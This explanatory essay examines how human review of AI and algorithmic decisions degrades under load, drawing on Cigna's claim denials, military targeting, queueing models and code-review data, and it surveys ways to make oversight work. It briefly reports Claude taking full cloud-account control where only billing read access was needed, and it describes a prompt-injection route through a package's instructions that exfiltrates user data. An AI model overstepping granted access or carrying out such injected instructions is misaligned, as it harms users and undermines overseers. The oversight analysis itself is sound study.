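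In 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on company documents and former employees, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor described signing in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

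Nick van Terheyden, a physician, got one of the refusals overturned. His doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D, and it confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled the test necessary seven months after van Terheyden had taken it. Few patients go that far, and one internal document estimated that 5 percent would appeal.

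Alan Muney, the doctor who led the design of PxDx, defended it on cost. A conventional refusal passes through a nurse and a medical director and can cost the insurer a few hundred dollars, more than many of the tests cost, so before PxDx Cigna had paid many of these claims without looking at them. Muney said the list let the company turn down claims it had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. On this view, the medical judgement was made when the list was drawn up, and doctors only applied it when they signed.

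In Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*, a Cigna spokesperson called PxDx "a simple tool to accelerate physician payments" and said the press had misrepresented it. Cigna said it pays correctly coded claims automatically, which leaves its doctors more time for complex cases. It also said that PxDx denies nobody care, because the review happens after treatment, and that a refusal costs patients nothing extra if they use in-network providers. When ProPublica asked whether doctors could reject claims without examining them, the company called that description incorrect but did not elaborate.

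Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its formal answer to their complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to decide whether certain services were medically necessary and therefore covered.

In March 2025, Dale Drozd, a federal judge in California, let part of the case proceed. The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its doctors did this by using PxDx. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Drozd found that this reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plans' plain language. He dismissed the claim for wrongful denial of benefits, with permission to amend it, and removed three plaintiffs whose claims, Cigna said, had never gone through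 PxDx. At this stage a judge considers only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case.

No court has yet decided whether they are. In August 2026, the two sides reported in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the patients to ask to represent a wider class. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

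If the 1.2-second figure is right, these doctors were rubber-stamping, however good the list was. Nobody can open a patient's file in that time, let alone notice that the list has missed something. Most of the refusals could still have been correct, because a simple rule about which tests suit which diagnoses might nearly always be right. Van Terheyden's case shows only that it was wrong at least once.

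### Twenty seconds for a target

Of these cases, military targeting has the highest stakes and the evidence that is hardest to check. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that Israeli officers had approved AI-assisted targets in as little as twenty seconds. Intelligence officers told the reporter, Yuval Abraham, that a system called Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he mostly confirmed that the target was a man and added nothing beyond a stamp of approval.

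The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and described its software as a tool for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. The two accounts could both be accurate, one about the rules and the other about practice, if officers under pressure did not carry out the required examinations. Outsiders cannot check because the officers were anonymous and the military keeps its records secret.

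Defenders of rapid approval often argue that the real review happens earlier. Before a target reaches the person who approves the strike, analysts may have spent days on it, lawyers may have set the limits, and a commander may have decided what kinds of target are worth attacking. Roorda's defence of NATO's targeting procedures makes this argument, and Muney's defence of PxDx has the same structure. A final glance is enough if the earlier work was good and nothing has changed since.

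Whether this works depends on what the earlier stages examined. According to +972, the army approved wider use of Lavender after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets and judged about 90 percent of them correct. That was a real review of the system, but it also showed that about one in ten marked people was wrongly marked, without identifying which ones. Reviewers could identify them only by examining individual cases, and confirming that a target was male would not spare any of the men marked by mistake.

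The US military's Maven Smart System combines sensor data and helps staff find and select targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that soldiers using Maven believed about 20 people could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If they were right, each person handles about a hundred times as many targets. But many of the 2,000 people's tasks involved collecting information and passing it along, so the time left for judging each target may not have shrunk a hundredfold. The comparison doesn't show how many bad targets the 20 people would stop.

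### Detection, time and volume

Estimating how much harm an approval step lets through requires both the error rate p and the detection rate d. Experiments can measure d well because the researcher knows which items are bad and can count how many of them people reject. They provide little information about p because the researcher also decides how often a bad item appears. Anthropic's study shows that testers approve most dangerous commands, but it doesn't measure how often Claude Code proposes one.

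Most of the cases give neither d nor p. ProPublica had review times and claim volumes, the Maven comparison has staff numbers, and the ICO had evidence of who was looked at. Such figures are still informative when they are extreme. If a doctor spends 1.2 seconds on a claim, d must be close to zero, even without an experiment to measure it, and the harm depends almost entirely on p. Independent doctors could estimate p by rereading a random sample of the refusals. A sample of 400 from the 300,000 would give the share of wrong refusals to within about five percentage points.

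Intermediate review times are harder to interpret. Twenty seconds is enough to check one fact but too short to weigh a body of intelligence. A few minutes, as with the Utah warrants, might be enough for an expert reading a familiar form. Only a test with known errors can show whether reviewers with this much time catch mistakes, and it has to take place in their normal work, where errors are rare and the decisions count. Evans and colleagues ran such a test in breast screening, but no insurer, recruiter or army discussed here has published anything comparable.

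## What real review costs in throughput

A reviewer who needs ten minutes to check a proposal properly, and has six hours a day for reviewing, can check 36 proposals a day. If an AI system makes a thousand proposals a day, the organisation needs about 28 such reviewers. A single reviewer would have 21.6 seconds for each proposal, about as long as Israeli officers reportedly spent on some targets.

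Suppose a reviewer costs $400 a day and ten of the thousand proposals are bad. Twenty-eight careful reviewers catch 90 percent of the bad proposals, so they stop nine for $11,200. One hurried reviewer who catches 13.6 percent, the rate in Anthropic's coding study, stops an average of about 1.4 for $400. Careful review therefore costs $10,800 more a day and stops about 7.6 more bad proposals, at roughly $1,400 each. If the AI improves until only one proposal in a thousand is bad, each extra catch costs about $14,000.

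The total time needed for review also grows with the AI's output. If the number of proposals doubles every year and each review still takes ten minutes, the organisation needs nearly 900 reviewers after five years.

### Queues form before reviewers are fully busy

Even a reviewer with enough hours for all the work will often have a queue, because proposals arrive unevenly. Four may come in at once, followed by none for half an hour. The reviewer cannot use idle time to get ahead on proposals that haven't arrived, so the next cluster has to wait.

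In the simplest model of a queue, proposals arrive at random, review times vary at random and there is one reviewer. The average wait before a review starts is then u/(1 − u) times the average review time, where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. For ten-minute reviews this gives:

| Share of time busy (u) | Reviews per six-hour day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 10 minutes |
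| 80% | 29 | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 32 | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 34 | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 99% | 36 | 16.5 hours |

A reviewer who is busy 99 percent of the time instead of 90 percent completes about three more reviews a day, but the average wait is eleven times as long. At 99 percent, that wait is 16.5 hours, or almost three working days, because the reviewer works on proposals for only six hours a day. The wait would be half as long if every review took exactly ten minutes. A queue that starts empty also takes a long time to reach the average wait at 99 percent. If proposals arrive faster than the reviewer can clear them, the queue keeps growing. For example, if 40 arrive each day and the reviewer clears 36, the backlog after 100 working days is 400 proposals, or about 11 days of work.

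Sharing a queue greatly shortens the wait for review. The 28 reviewers with a thousand proposals a day would be busy 99.2 percent of the time. A proposal would wait about 21 hours on average if each reviewer had a separate queue, but about 43 minutes if they all shared one. This only works if any reviewer can judge any proposal, so a hospital could not use it to send a radiologist's backlog to a pharmacist.

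Waits also add up when an agent needs several approvals in a row. If the reviewer is busy 90 percent of the time, each approval takes 100 minutes on average, including the review. An agent that needs five approvals is stopped for more than eight hours, even if its own work takes seconds. To get prompt, careful reviews, an organisation has to pay for reviewers who are idle part of the time.

### How a backlog shortens reviews

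The easiest way to shorten a queue is to spend less time on each item. If the reviewer who is busy 90 percent of the time takes eight minutes per proposal instead of ten, that share falls to 72 percent and the average wait falls by more than three quarters, from 90 minutes to about 21.

Long queues tend to shorten because reviewers start checking each item less carefully. A manager therefore cannot tell from a short queue whether there are enough reviewers or whether they have started to skim.

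*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report that Australia's Gradient Institute prepared for the government, calls this problem *oversight saturation*. Agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow, so scrutiny weakens. The report warns that this weakening can be under way long before any particular failure gets through.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, based on the risk of the items and the period. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. In the example above, the 37th proposal of the day would wait until the next day instead of taking time from the other 36. Managers can then see the shortage as a delay and pay to fix it.

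A limit like this protects scrutiny only if someone has measured how much a person can review before the detection rate drops. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what overseers catch under their normal load with what reviewers find when they have enough time and resources.

### Ten times faster, or 180 times

Take a job that lasts 60 minutes, of which 6 are human review. Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing, gives the most that such a job can gain when only part of it speeds up. If review is a share s of the original time and the rest becomes m times faster, then

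speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/m)

Here s is 0.1, as it was for the ten-day project with one day of approval, so the limit is again tenfold. The job can go faster than that only if the review itself gets shorter:

| Machine's share of the work | Review | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 6 minutes | 11.4 minutes | 5.3 times |
| 100 times faster | 6 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 9.2 times |
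| Instant | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 times |
| Instant | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 180 times |

The last two rows use the same machine, so the 18-fold speedup in the last row comes entirely from less scrutiny, though a manager who tracked only output might credit the AI.

When reviewers hurry, the number of bad jobs they approve grows much faster than their output. Suppose 1 percent of jobs are bad, a six-minute review catches 90 percent of them, and a 20-second glance catches 13.6 percent. A careful reviewer who handles ten jobs an hour approves a bad one about once in 100 hours. A hurried reviewer who handles 180 an hour approves about three every two hours. Output is 18 times higher, but about 156 times as many bad jobs pass. The extra speed in this example comes only from checking less carefully. If a better display let the reviewer find the same errors in 20 seconds as in six minutes,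 output would rise just as much with no loss of accuracy.

Queues can also cancel the tenfold gain. If the faster machine sends the reviewer enough work to keep them busy 90 percent of the time, the average wait for a six-minute review is 54 minutes. The organisation completes more jobs, but each still takes an average of an hour from start to finish, as it did before the AI arrived.

### Human effort that grows with the task

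Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, extends Amdahl's law to people who direct AI agents. Liang treats a task as a series of decisions. Some are routine and others are novel, meaning that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. People have to specify what they want, check the output, correct mistakes and divide the work into pieces that an agent can handle. If each of these takes a fixed average effort per decision, then

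human effort = number of decisions × (specifying + checking + correcting + dividing)

A task with twice as many decisions takes twice the human effort. Better agents reduce the terms in brackets, but the effort still grows with the number of decisions unless all four terms fall to zero.

In Liang's version of Amdahl's law, the share of the work that is novel limits how much agents can speed it up. If 90 percent of scientific work is routine and 10 percent is insight that has to come one step at a time, unlimited agents make science about ten times faster. Liang notes that this fits a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. A tenfold speed-up would fit the century into ten years, and finishing in five would require insight to be only 5 percent of the work.

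As agents improve, checking makes up a larger share of the remaining human effort. In one of Liang's simulations, specifying a decision takes one unit of effort and checking it takes 0.05. If the agent can infer none of what the person wants, each decision takes the person 1.05 units. If it can infer 99 percent, each decision takes 0.06 units, five sixths of which is checking. Liang chose the amount of effort for checking in advance, so the simulation illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

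Liang calls the basic result "essentially bookkeeping" and sets out five assumptions behind it. Three of them could fail in ways that save people a lot of work:

- Decisions are roughly independent. In practice, one high-level instruction may settle many at once.
- Checking requires someone to inspect the output. Automated tests and formal proofs can remove much of that work.
- Agents do not learn during a task. One that did would need less and less instruction, and Liang considers this the likeliest way for the model to fail.

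The other two assumptions matter less. Liang assumes decisions are either novel or routine, but partly predictable ones would still need some human input. Liang also assumes that people know what they want at the start, but those who work it out along the way have to be more involved.

People may still have to do less checking than the model predicts. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. For the work between checks to have at least an 80 percent chance of being free of mistakes, someone has to check it every 22 steps, so longer tasks need proportionally more checks. But at 99.9 percent reliability, a check every 223 steps is enough. Each tenfold cut in the error rate means a task of the same length needs about a tenth as many checks. If agents' error rates fall faster than their tasks lengthen, people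 will have fewer checks to do per task.

### When sending everything to a person catches less

If reviewers tire, a heavier load delays each review and lowers its quality. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 safe and the other 83 dangerous, meaning that they either needed a person's approval or should be blocked outright. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a person.

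The simulated person's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many reviews they have done:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything in the first C reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 50 percent at the 50th review and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

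Turan treated letting a forbidden action run as 50 times as costly as a needless review. With a tireless reviewer, those costs favour sending almost everything to a person. Once the reviewer tires, sending everything is no longer the safest choice:

| Reviewer's capacity | Share sent to a person at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is sent |
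|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If a reviewer has capacity for 25 actions, sending them every action lets about 47 of the 83 dangerous ones through, compared with about 35 at the safest setting. Even the safest setting sends the reviewer 80 actions, more than three times their capacity.

Sending fewer actions to the reviewer helps only because the guard separates safe actions from dangerous ones better than chance. Under Turan's formula, even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, and actions that run automatically get no review, so sending everything would be safest if the guard chose at random. A useful guard keeps safe actions away from the reviewer, so more of the early, reliable reviews go to dangerous ones.

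Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption. Real reviewers may catch far fewer dangerous actions from the start. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers refused a smaller share of dangerous commands than Turan's simulated reviewer catches when exhausted. Two thirds of the actions in the simulation were dangerous, whereas nearly everything a coding agent proposes in ordinary use is harmless. The simulation gives a good reason to test whether reviewers do better with fewer items, but its percentages don't apply to any actual workplace.

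### What happened to code review

Software teams have already run into these limits. In many teams, a second developer reviews each pull request before it is merged into the shared code. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph.

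Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that lines per change at Meta rose 106 percent in a year and changes per developer rose 51 percent, which means each developer produced roughly three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Houck's earlier research found that developers would ideally spend about 7 percent of their time on review, which is enough for about 17 ten-minute reviews in a 40-hour week.

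Pull requests that agents write by themselves wait longest for a reviewer. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) draws on 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams. These are 75th percentiles, so three quarters of pull requests are at or below each figure:

| | Unassisted | AI-assisted | Written by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 157 | 408 | 293 |
| Wait for a reviewer | 3.4 hours | 8.3 hours | 17.6 hours |
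| Start of review to merge | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 6.4 hours |

The AI-assisted changes were 2.6 times as large as the unassisted ones but got through review sooner. LinearB, which sells software for managing engineering teams, suggests that reviewers may be scanning for major problems instead of reading everything. The review times include pauses while people wait for each other, so they don't show how long anyone spent reading. The long wait for review of agents' work could mean that reviewers have no time for more, but they may also put the work off because it is large and unfamiliar, or because nobody clearly owns it.

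*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a single software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached it after ten months. By then total pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

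The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number with a human comment still rose by about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, but reviewers with twice the load and larger changes were probably not reading each one as closely as before.

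The company's delays followed the same pattern. At the worst point in 2025, one pull request in ten took more than 66 hours from first commit to completion. That figure later fell, but pull requests that received a human comment remained slower than before the surge. The slowest tenth of those had taken more than 63 hours before the surge, then took more than 114 at the peak and more than about 73 in 2026. The company had cleared its backlog by sending a smaller share of the work through real review, without making that review faster than it had been before the surge.

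He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. The missing reviews might have caught few problems, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same ones. Reversals are a crude measure, though, because many defects never lead to one.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) is much more pessimistic. Faros, which sells engineering analytics, used data on 22,000 developers to compare periods of low and high AI use within the same teams. When AI use was high, the median wait for a first review was 157 percent longer, the median time in review was 442 percent longer and the average pull request was 51 percent larger. Merges without any review, by a human or an AI, rose 31 percent. That is a relative increase, so it doesn't show what share of merges went unreviewed.

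Faros also found 54 percent more bugs per developer and more than three times as many incidents per pull request. The incident figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of its data. Monthly incidents rose 58 percent and merged pull requests per developer rose 16 percent. If both figures came from the same teams and those teams did not change in size, incidents per pull request would have risen about 36 percent. Other changes during the same period may also explain part of the decline in quality.

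Estimates of how much code escapes human review vary widely. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents, merged or not, and found no recorded review for 61.4 percent, review only by other agents for 22.6 percent and visible human participation in 15.9 percent. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79.0 percent of merged pull requests by a human and an AI together had no outside review or comment. Among those by an AI alone, only 1.3 percent closed without any comment or review. The gap between 1.3 and 61.4 percent suggests that the estimates depend heavily on which projects researchers choose and what they count as a review.

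Many organisations now use AI to review code as well as write it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that was sponsored by a company selling AI code review. Forty-five percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47 percent said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code the agents had written. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

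AI review may not be enough to relieve the people who remain responsible. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. Developers who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests, though overloaded developers may be the quickest to adopt it, which could hide some benefit. Developers found it most useful when the company gave review enough support and resources, when authors did more checking before asking for a review, and when reviewers concentrated on what mattered most.

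## Getting more scrutiny from each hour of review

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each proposal checks six an hour. If 1 percent of proposals are bad and the reviewer catches 90 percent of those, they stop one bad proposal about every 18.5 hours. In general,

bad proposals stopped per hour = p × d / t

where t is the time per proposal in hours and p covers only the proposals that reach the reviewer. An organisation can improve the result by sending reviewers the proposals most likely to be bad, helping them catch more of the bad ones, or shortening each check without lowering d. It can also stop approving decisions one by one and control the system in another way.

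### Reviewing where the stakes justify it

The simplest remedy is to stop reviewing proposals that could do little damage. Review is worth its cost, c, if the harm it prevents on average, p × d × H, is at least c, so the harm from a bad decision, H, must be at least c / (p × d). If 1 percent of proposals are bad (p), reviewers catch 90 percent of them (d) and a check costs $20, H must be at least about $2,222. A lender with these figures would review a freeze that could cost $5,000 but let its software send a reminder that could cost $50 without review.

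The $2,222 threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. It rises to about $22,200 if the error rate falls to 0.1 percent, and to about $14,700 if a $20 check catches only 13.6 percent of bad proposals. False rejections raise it too. If reviewers reject 1 percent of good proposals and each of those mistakes costs $1,000, the average cost of a check increases by $9.90 and the threshold rises to about $3,300.

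The rule's main weakness is that H is often unknown. Organisations usually estimate it from the type of action, but a proposal may be bad because it does more than its type suggests. For example, Claude chose full control of a cloud account for a task that needed only read access to billing. Suppose bad proposals in a "routine" category usually cost $200, but one in a thousand costs $5 million. The average harm is about $5,200, so the whole category is worth reviewing, even though the usual harm is less than a tenth of the threshold.

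An organisation can also limit H instead of guessing it. A lender might cap the sum an agent can move, or make every freeze reversible for a day. The software developer Willison (2026) favours this approach for coding agents and looks for ways to run them without access to data or tools that could do serious damage.

Another way to choose what to review is by the AI's confidence. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people judged whether statements were true, with or without a probability estimate from GPT-4o. The researchers compared several ways of dividing the work:

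| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

In the best arrangement, the AI decided whenever it put the chance that a statement was true below 33 percent or above 69 percent, and people decided the rest. This lost little scrutiny, because people spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI put that chance at 100 percent than when it put it at 50 percent. But people also found the remaining cases hard, and were right 62 percent of the time when the AI put the chance at 50 percent.

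The benefit may shrink as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. The experiment also counted every mistake equally. A lender should consider both the probability and the harm of a mistake, since a 2 percent chance of losing $100,000 matters far more than a 40 percent chance of losing $50.

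Selective review gives up on having a person in every decision. Below the threshold, the software decides alone.

### Approving plans and batches

Suppose an agent's task takes 50 steps. A user who spends six seconds approving each one spends five minutes in total, enough to read a one-page plan carefully. The plan is also easier to judge than the individual steps, because it shows what they are for.

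However, reviewers can catch only the faults that are visible in the plan. If 40 percent of all faults are visible at that stage and a careful reader catches 90 percent of those, the reader catches 36 percent overall, well above the 13.6 percent that testers caught when they approved single commands in Anthropic's study. At the same 90 percent catch rate, reading the plan catches more faults than those testers did if more than about 15 percent of faults are visible in it. Nobody knows the true share, and it can't be inferred from users' much higher rejection rate for plans.

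Mitchell and colleagues also recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows the reviewer all its changes together. This reveals faults that would not appear in a plan, but it is safe only if the changes don't take effect until they are approved or if someone can undo them.

With either method, a person still approves every task but no longer every action, and both methods fail if the agent's account of its work is wrong. An agent may depart from an approved plan or summarise a batch inaccurately. Software can reduce the first risk by stopping the agent when it attempts something outside the plan. For the second, Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs of their actions.

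### Auditing a random sample

An auditor picks past decisions at random and rechecks them, taking as much time as each one needs. The amount of work depends only on the sample size. If a fault affects 5 percent of decisions, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one example, whether the lender makes ten thousand decisions a month or ten million. At half an hour per file, the audit takes 30 hours.

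Audits are good at finding recurring faults, such as an agent's habit of guessing borrowers' sex from their names. But if one decision in 10,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 60 decisions has only a 0.6 percent chance of including a catastrophic one, and even then the audit finds it after the harm has happened.

The threat of an audit gives reviewers less reason to be careful when errors are rare, because the auditor nearly always finds a correct outcome. Yin and colleagues showed this for random spot checks. Auditors can avoid this problem by examining the review as well as the outcome, for instance by asking the reviewer which documents supported the decision.

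Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for other signs of weak review, such as a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, someone who knows the employer counts opened attachments can open them all without reading any. Audits still work when the original reviewer was tired.

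A company can use audits alongside individual approval or in place of it. If audits replace approval, people supervise the system "over the loop", and nobody sees most decisions.

### Planting errors and paying for catches

Planting errors on purpose can keep reviewers attentive as well as measure what they catch. In airport security, the established example, software known as threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener flags it, a message explains that the threat was artificial; otherwise, the software records a miss. This lets the airport measure screeners' performance without waiting for a real threat.

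Paying reviewers for each planted error they catch, as Yin and colleagues propose, also makes the bonus far smaller. For the $1 check described earlier, it had to reach $1,111 per correct outcome at an error rate of 0.1 percent. If the employer plants errors in 5 percent of items, that share replaces the natural error rate in the formula:

bonus per catch ≥ $1 / (0.05 × 0.9) ≈ $22

A reviewer with 300 items a day would see 15 planted errors, catch 13 or 14 of them and earn about $300 in bonuses instead of $333,000. The new bonus also stays the same no matter how reliable the AI becomes.

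Planting fewer errors saves review time but requires a larger bonus. If 1 percent of items contain planted errors, the bonus must be about $111 per catch. Bonuses still cost an average of $1 per item, but the reviewer's income becomes less predictable, and people who dislike risk would want more pay.

This scheme needs further rules at an approval step, because otherwise a reviewer could collect every bonus by rejecting everything. In the setting that Yin and colleagues study, workers must supply the right answer, so rejecting the AI's answer isn't enough. An employer could similarly require reviewers to identify the fault in any proposal they reject, and could deduct pay for rejecting good ones.

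The planted errors also have to look real. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering an AI's correct output or reusing past AI mistakes that people corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce in bulk, but past mistakes are harder to recognise as tests. With either method, the software must stop a planted error from taking effect if the reviewer approves it.

The evidence for the payment scheme is a proof and simulations. In a simulation based on an election survey, a version that also chose which items to send to people reached the same statistical precision for about 80 percent less money. But the simulated workers responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes, and real reviewers may not. Evidence on whether planted targets make people more attentive is mixed. Known targets helped in Becker and colleagues' laboratory task, but test cases did not improve detection in breast screening.

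Seeding the work with prepared errors keeps a person in every decision. If 5 percent of items are seeded, checking them takes about a twentieth of reviewers' time, and someone also has to prepare the errors. When a reviewer misses several in a row, the employer can step in, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can avoid anchoring on the AI's answer by recording their own first. A loan officer would read the borrower's file, write down whether to freeze the account, and only then see what the agent proposed. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved the decisions they made with algorithms. The record also shows auditors what the officer thought before seeing the agent's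 proposal.

This takes longer because the officer has to do the whole job. If reading a file from scratch takes ten minutes and checking the agent's summary takes three, the officer completes 36 files instead of 120 in six hours. Resolving disagreements takes more time. Suppose 300 files include three bad proposals, and the officer's judgement conflicts with two of those and with a tenth of the good ones. That leaves about 32 disagreements, only two of which involve a bad proposal.

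Some people may also cling to their first answer. People in the fact-checking experiment overrated their own judgement, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute at least 7.7 percent of the wrong answers to mistakes in combining that judgement with the AI's estimate. The experiment did not test judgement-first review, but writing down an answer could make an overconfident person harder to persuade. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

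Judgement-first review suits decisions that a person could make alone. A programmer can't write a thousand lines of code to compare with an agent's version, but could list beforehand which files the change should affect. An employer short of time could apply the method to a random 5 percent of cases, which would also give reviewers some practice at the underlying work. Applying it to every case keeps a person in every decision and makes it hard for them to approve without thinking.

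### Letting AI do part of the checking

AI can take on checks that people do badly or have no time for. The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic's coding study, where auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Its block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer, while the testers' rate fell.

Anthropic then had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the check with synthetic examples. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the check more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught.

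Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack in which each step looks like ordinary programming. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the package's tests, and the download tool secretly sends the user's data elsewhere.

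An AI checker may also have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. Two copies of one model, for example, might both apply a lending rule that has been repealed. If two checkers each catch 90 percent of bad proposals and their misses are independent, only 1 percent get past both. If they miss the same ones, 10 percent get past both, the same as with one checker.

Anthropic's study doesn't settle this, because the research vendor planted the commands and Claude's own mistakes may differ from those. Auto mode did miss a larger share of Claude's real oversteps, but that test used an earlier version, so the cause may not be shared blind spots.

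Organisations can reduce the overlap in errors between an AI system and its AI checker by using a checker from another developer or giving the checker information the first system lacked. Where a question has a definite answer, they can also use ordinary software such as a database lookup, which would not repeat a language model's misunderstanding of the law. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that need no judgement, such as whether an account number belongs to the named borrower.

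Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, objects that an AI verifier must itself be verified, and that a person who relies on an unverified one is certifying work that nobody has reviewed. This objection is serious where the law requires a person to have examined the case, but weaker where the aim is to prevent harm, because testers can check a verifier's accuracy without rereading all its work. A trial with 400 known bad proposals would measure a 90 percent detection rate to within about three percentage points, however many proposals the verifier handles afterwards. Testers would still learn little about kinds of error that nobody thought to include.

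AI can point out possible faults and leave every decision to a human reviewer, or it can approve the proposals it judges safe so that people see only the rest. Anthropic uses the second arrangement, but returns to manual approval after the AI blocks three proposals in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Limiting what enters review

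A company can limit its reviewers' workload by slowing its own agents, as Reid and colleagues recommend. A patent office, court or scientific journal has less control over its workload, because anyone may submit and AI makes submissions easier to write. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's total. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

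*The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, March 2026) argues that limiting AI output to what people can process is the only way to bound expected losses where errors are severe and no mechanical check exists. AI's autonomous use in such fields would therefore shrink as its capability grew. This claim is too strong, because expected losses also depend on the error rate and the harm per error. They can fall if AI's error rate drops faster than its output grows.

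*Flow-by-Flow*, a later paper, presents the limit on submissions per person as a way to delay overload. Naito argues that submissions can grow by a percentage each year, while hiring adds at best a steady number of reviewers. If the workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers once delays overload by only 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95 percent cut in the workload delays it by 11.4 years. The limit instead slows the growth itself.

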